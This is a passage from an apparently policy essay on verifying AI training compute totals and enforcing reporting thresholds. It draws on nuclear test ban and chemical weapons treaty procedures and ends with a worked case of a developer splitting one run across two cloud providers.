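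Companies that own their chips should have the same duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal.

The burden on small developers is light because most never reach a tenth of the threshold. At 40% of peak speed and $2.50 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.7 million on H100 chips, and a day of paperwork adds little work for a company that spends this much on one run.

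### Safe harbours for ordinary practices

A safe harbour is a stated set of conditions under which the authority treats a practice as compliant. The four practices that cause most of the difficulty each need their own conditions.

| Practice | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Stopping and resuming | One run identity at every provider, a running total in each checkpoint, and a log entry for each restart |
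| Fine-tuning and updates | The developer adds each planned update to the model's total before training starts |
| Training at several sites | One named party adds up the computation and files each site's share |
| Distillation, merging and other reuse | A hash and a training total for every model whose weights went in, and a count of the tokens that any teacher processed or generated |

If a developer meets the conditions, the authority presumes that the arrangement has an ordinary purpose and closes any flag that the declared pattern explains. The safe harbour shouldn't exempt any computation from the count, so an evader gains little from it, since meeting the conditions would reveal the total the evader wants to hide. A developer that falsifies its records should lose the protection for the whole run.

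A developer that does not meet a condition has not broken the rule, but it may have to answer questions. This matters to small companies, whose logs are often incomplete. The authority could give them free software that records the required items.

Developers also need a way to ask about techniques that no safe harbour covers. The authority could answer within 30 days and publish the ruling without the company's name, so that firms without lawyers can rely on it too. If the authority misses the deadline, the developer should be free to start, and a later unfavourable ruling should apply only to runs that begin after it.

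### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A declaration covers only the runs that a developer expects to be large. Lifland (November 2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that frontier companies account for all their computation. They would regularly report how much they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would verify the reports. He wants to make it possible to slow down AI development. The auditors would have to establish that the computation they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no hidden computation elsewhere. Lifland describes his confidence in the argument as medium.

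*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists what the company would log. Every entry includes the chip-hours, chip type and time window, and the other fields depend on the workload.

| Workload | Further fields |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and data sets, the workloads and AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
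| Internal use of models | Access key, model, number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the workloads it monitors |

For the last three types, the company also keeps a transcript unless it has promised not to retain the data. It then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, estimates how much hardware stood idle, and separates work that could make its models more capable from work that couldn't. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing each use's share of the computation every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as harmless. In their example, 64% of the computation goes into research that improves capabilities and 19% into serving customers.

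The most useful fields for a compute rule are the pointers between jobs, which could link workloads that look separate to a cloud company. But the fields for research jobs don't include the checkpoint a job started from. A regulator that wanted to count compute by lineage would have to add a field for the checkpoint's hash.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This is their own estimate for a system that companies have yet to build. If the 6% refers to a company's entire computation, it could still hide very large runs. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10^25, more than seven times the European threshold. Such a disclosure could show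 roughly what a company does with its chips, but it couldn't rule out an undeclared run above the threshold.

Some of the error could arise without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies moving work to computers that the disclosure doesn't cover, or classifying capability research as something else. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

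It is also unclear who would do the auditing. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for external auditors, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document names none, sets no detailed standards and carries no penalties. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI usually removes confidential information. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding full independence. A company can reasonably remove a trade secret from a published report, but the authority should receive the complete version.

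Logging every workload would be too expensive for a small developer, so only the largest companies should have to do it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want any new measure to cost little if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

### Small breaches and disputed yields

Governments have dealt with ambiguous measurements near a limit before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for purposes such as excavation, so that neither side could disguise a weapons test as engineering. It also had an aggregation rule, which limited several charges set off together to a total of 1,500 kilotons.

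Weapons designers couldn't predict yields exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could demand consultations about them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the text. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, added that the United States would review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. He also told the American ambassador not to commit to a specific size for permissible breaches.

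Fred Iklé, director of the American arms control agency, had objected in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the understanding was "too loose" and could make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

Similar surprises happen in training. Under a treaty that bans undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory might plan a run of 9.7 × 10^25 and end at 1.01 × 10^26 because the model wrote longer answers during reinforcement learning than its engineers expected. The treaty could excuse one such overshoot a year, of up to 5%, if the laboratory reports it promptly. Stating a percentage meets Iklé's objection, but it could also tempt laboratories to aim for 1.04 × 10^26. The exception should therefore waive only the penalty and keep the duties that apply above the limit.

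The disputes over Soviet tests were about measurement. American analysts estimated the yields from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. But hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so the same explosion looks larger elsewhere. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska came out at 300 kilotons when analysts applied the Nevada formula.

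In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested. This made the United States less likely to miss a real breach but more likely to mistake a legal test for one. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but all were within the scatter expected from legal explosions. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blame incorrect claims of cheating on the failure to account for geological differences.

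Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the administration held that the United States shouldn't ratify the treaty until the Soviets agreed to better verification. In 1988 Washington's preferred method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, but American officials insisted that the test had complied. The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990, as the Senate Intelligence Committee records.

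A cautious estimate, like the Air Force panel's, is reasonable for deciding whom to question, but an accusation should use the best estimate and state its error. The authority should also test its methods on runs of known size at each provider. Similarly, the treaty's original protocol required the two sides to exchange yields from each type of test site.

Combining measurements helps as well. Van der Vink and Paine give the uncertainty that remains after combining n independent methods, each accurate to within a factor K, as

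F = e^(ln K / √n)

With K = 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. An authority can estimate a training run's compute from its hardware, its parameters or its energy use, but the hardware and energy estimates both depend on how long and how intensively the chips ran. Those two estimates therefore share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

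### The private request for an explanation

The authority should apply the same automatic screen to all developers above a published size, so that officials can't choose whom to flag. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that uniform compute limits are hard to use against a single disliked company. A flag should stay confidential and shouldn't delay a release. At this stage it places no burden on a small developer, because the providers already hold the records.

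The authority then asks the developer about the flagged workloads. It can borrow tested wording for this request from chemical weapons inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a government ten days to answer another government's doubts, and the answer must include "an explanation of how the information provided resolves the matter". Under the same requirement, a developer that sent its logs would also have to explain how they resolve the authority's doubts.

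If the first answer is inadequate, the convention provides for several further steps:

1. The requesting state can ask the Executive Council, a body of member governments, to obtain clarification, again within ten days.
2. If it is still not satisfied, it can request further clarification, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence and write a factual report.
3. If that doesn't help either, it can request a special session of the Council.
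4. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, it can take the matter to a special session of all member states.

A state can also demand an inspection at any time without going through these steps.

The draft AI treaty that would let inspectors have chips switched off borrows this procedure but cuts the deadline to five days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains that digital developments spread quickly and that even five days may be too long. The right deadline depends on the size of the cluster. In ten days, 2,000 H100 chips perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the European threshold, so waiting for a small company's answer does little harm. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, which is above the threshold, so its operator should have to answer within a day or two, and can afford the staff to do so.

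A request for clarification should list the accounts, dates and totals that led to the flag and ask only about those. The authority should first get leases and outage records from the providers, so that small developers have less work to do. It should also publish how many of its requests led to no further action.

Requests can be a form of harassment, especially if rivals can trigger them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither state involved can vote. If the Council later finds that a state abused its right to request inspections, it considers making that state pay some of the cost. A compute rule could likewise charge a competitor for repeated groundless complaints.

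### Checking a secret without open disclosure

If the explanation leaves a factual question open, the authority can run a technical check limited to that question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* describes how inspectors can work inside a sensitive site. They begin with the least intrusive method and move to others only if necessary. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present, and have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material.

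A compute inspector could follow the same order. The provider would first confirm the chip-hours, and someone would then compare the hashes of two checkpoints. The inspector would have part of the training repeated in a secure facility only if these steps failed. Cankaya's proposed facility would repeat and cross-check its own calculations, so that neither side has to trust any single digital component.

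A commercial developer might use such a check to keep its model size and token count secret. The output would show whether two workloads belong to one run and whether the total exceeds the threshold. A military laboratory could conceal everything except its sealed chip records, and the inspectors would learn whether a run stayed below the treaty limit but not what the model was for. If the records were incomplete, the output would be "unresolved". The authority should pay for a small developer's check, because a secure facility could cost more than the company's legal budget.

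According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, such methods can't remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy. A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages can reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Better analysis makes it easier to detect a prohibited run, but also to infer secrets from the same data. If the parties respond by sharing less, domestic opponents of the treaty can use the resulting uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

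The proposed remedy, "filterability", requires that the monitored party can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is a conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. The problem is milder for a domestic regulator, which has confidentiality duties and doesn't compete with the company.

Treaty parties therefore have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The Nixon and Ford administrations later accepted yield estimates that could be off by a factor of two, because they expected to notice sustained cheating and thought one undetected test would bring little military advantage. The second reason may not hold for AI, where a single undeclared run can produce a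 complete model.

### When a party refuses to explain

A refusal to answer can be honest, since the answer may contain a military secret or a small company's lawyer may have advised silence. A country that gives chemical weapons inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. It may protect its national security but may not use this right to conceal a violation. The inspectors' final report describes how much access and cooperation they received.

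A compute rule could adopt the same sequence. A developer that won't hand over its logs must offer an alternative, such as the secure check or a sworn statement from an independent engineer. If the developer refuses every alternative, the authority should decide from the evidence it has and may use the upper end of the plausible range as the developer's total.

If a developer refuses to answer, the disputed amount of compute is settled against it. The refusal doesn't prove that the developer meant to evade the rule, because a company with no such plan may also refuse. If it did count as proof, an authority could send a demanding letter and treat silence as an admission of evasion. Under a treaty, the other parties can take the unresolved case to a meeting of all members. The parties should agree in advance on what happens after that, since governments are unlikely to agree during a crisis.

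### Decision, consequence and appeal

Officials who did not investigate the case should make the decision, with separate findings on whether the computation counts, whether the developer declared it, and whether the developer meant to avoid the rule. For the first two findings, the officials need only conclude that a breach is more likely than not, because a developer wrongly found in breach only has to file a notification and run some tests. A finding of structuring needs much stronger evidence, because if the authority punished every developer whose probability of structuring was 89%, as in the earlier example, about one in nine would be innocent.

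| Finding | Proof of purpose | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The total is below the threshold | Not needed | The authority closes the case in writing |
| The developer slightly overshot its estimate and reported it promptly | Not needed | Notification and a private consultation |
| The developer failed to add up or declare the run | Not needed | Notification, the overdue tests and a modest late fee |
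| The developer hid the total but tested and secured the model | Needed | A substantial fine |
| The developer hid the total to avoid the tests, or knowingly lied to the authority | Needed | The largest fines, and an outside auditor for later runs |

A small company could afford a late fee of 1% of the run's chip cost, and the fee would still grow with the size of the run. Repeated accidents should bring a closer review, as Scowcroft proposed for nuclear tests. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could deny access to customers who break the rules. Losing a cluster in the middle of a run can cost more than a fine, so the authority should need a final decision or a court order before it can require a provider to cut off access.

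An appeal should suspend any fine but not the duty to notify and test the model, because the public remains exposed during the case. After the American bank seizures, almost no owner pursued a case to a judge's decision. Small developers therefore need a written procedure without a hearing fee, and the authority should repay their costs if they win. If the authority misses its deadline, it should no longer be able to impose the fine, but it should still be able to require a correct compute total.

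### One run on two clouds

A company with 60 employees trains a model for 100 days on 1,600 H100 chips at each of two cloud providers. At 40% of peak speed, each cluster performs about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company has filed no declaration, so the safe harbour for several sites doesn't apply. Both providers report a customer above 10^24 FLOP. The customers have different names, but both clusters sent and received bursts of data of the same size at the same times, about every 40 minutes. The authority's screen flags the pair after the run has finished, and the company receives a private request with ten days to answer.

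In one version of the case, the company replies on the sixth day that the workloads are one run. It says that the first provider had only 1,600 chips free and that a reseller opened the second account in its own name, and both statements match the providers' records. The company originally planned to use 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its engineers later extended the training and nobody revised the estimate. The company asks for the secure check to protect its design, and the check confirms only that the workloads belong together and that the total is above 10^25 FLOP.

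The authority finds that the computation counts and that the company failed to declare it, but sees no sign of structuring. The company notifies the European Commission, carries out the overdue tests and pays a late fee of about $190,000, or 1% of its chip costs. It appeals the fee in writing, arguing that the extension was an accident, but loses because even the original plan was large enough to require a declaration.

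In the other version, the company replies that the accounts belong to unrelated projects. The authority points to the matching bursts of data and offers the secure check, but the company refuses it and proposes no alternative. From the traffic and the chip-hours, the authority concludes that the workloads are one run of at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the company refused the check, the authority can treat that amount as settled, but it still has no proof that the company meant to evade the rules.

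That proof comes from the second provider's email archive. Before the run began, a manager had written that the training should be split so that "the regulator never sees one job over the line". An engineer confirms in an interview that the first provider had offered enough chips for the whole run, and that provider's quote supports her account. A budget shows the company had cancelled the safety tests that a notification would have required. The authority finds the company structured the run to avoid those tests and lied about the link. It imposes a large fine and appoints an auditor for the company's next runs.

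On appeal, the company says it only wanted to hide the model's size from its cloud providers. The court rejects this explanation because the company could have notified the authority in confidence but instead gave it a false answer.
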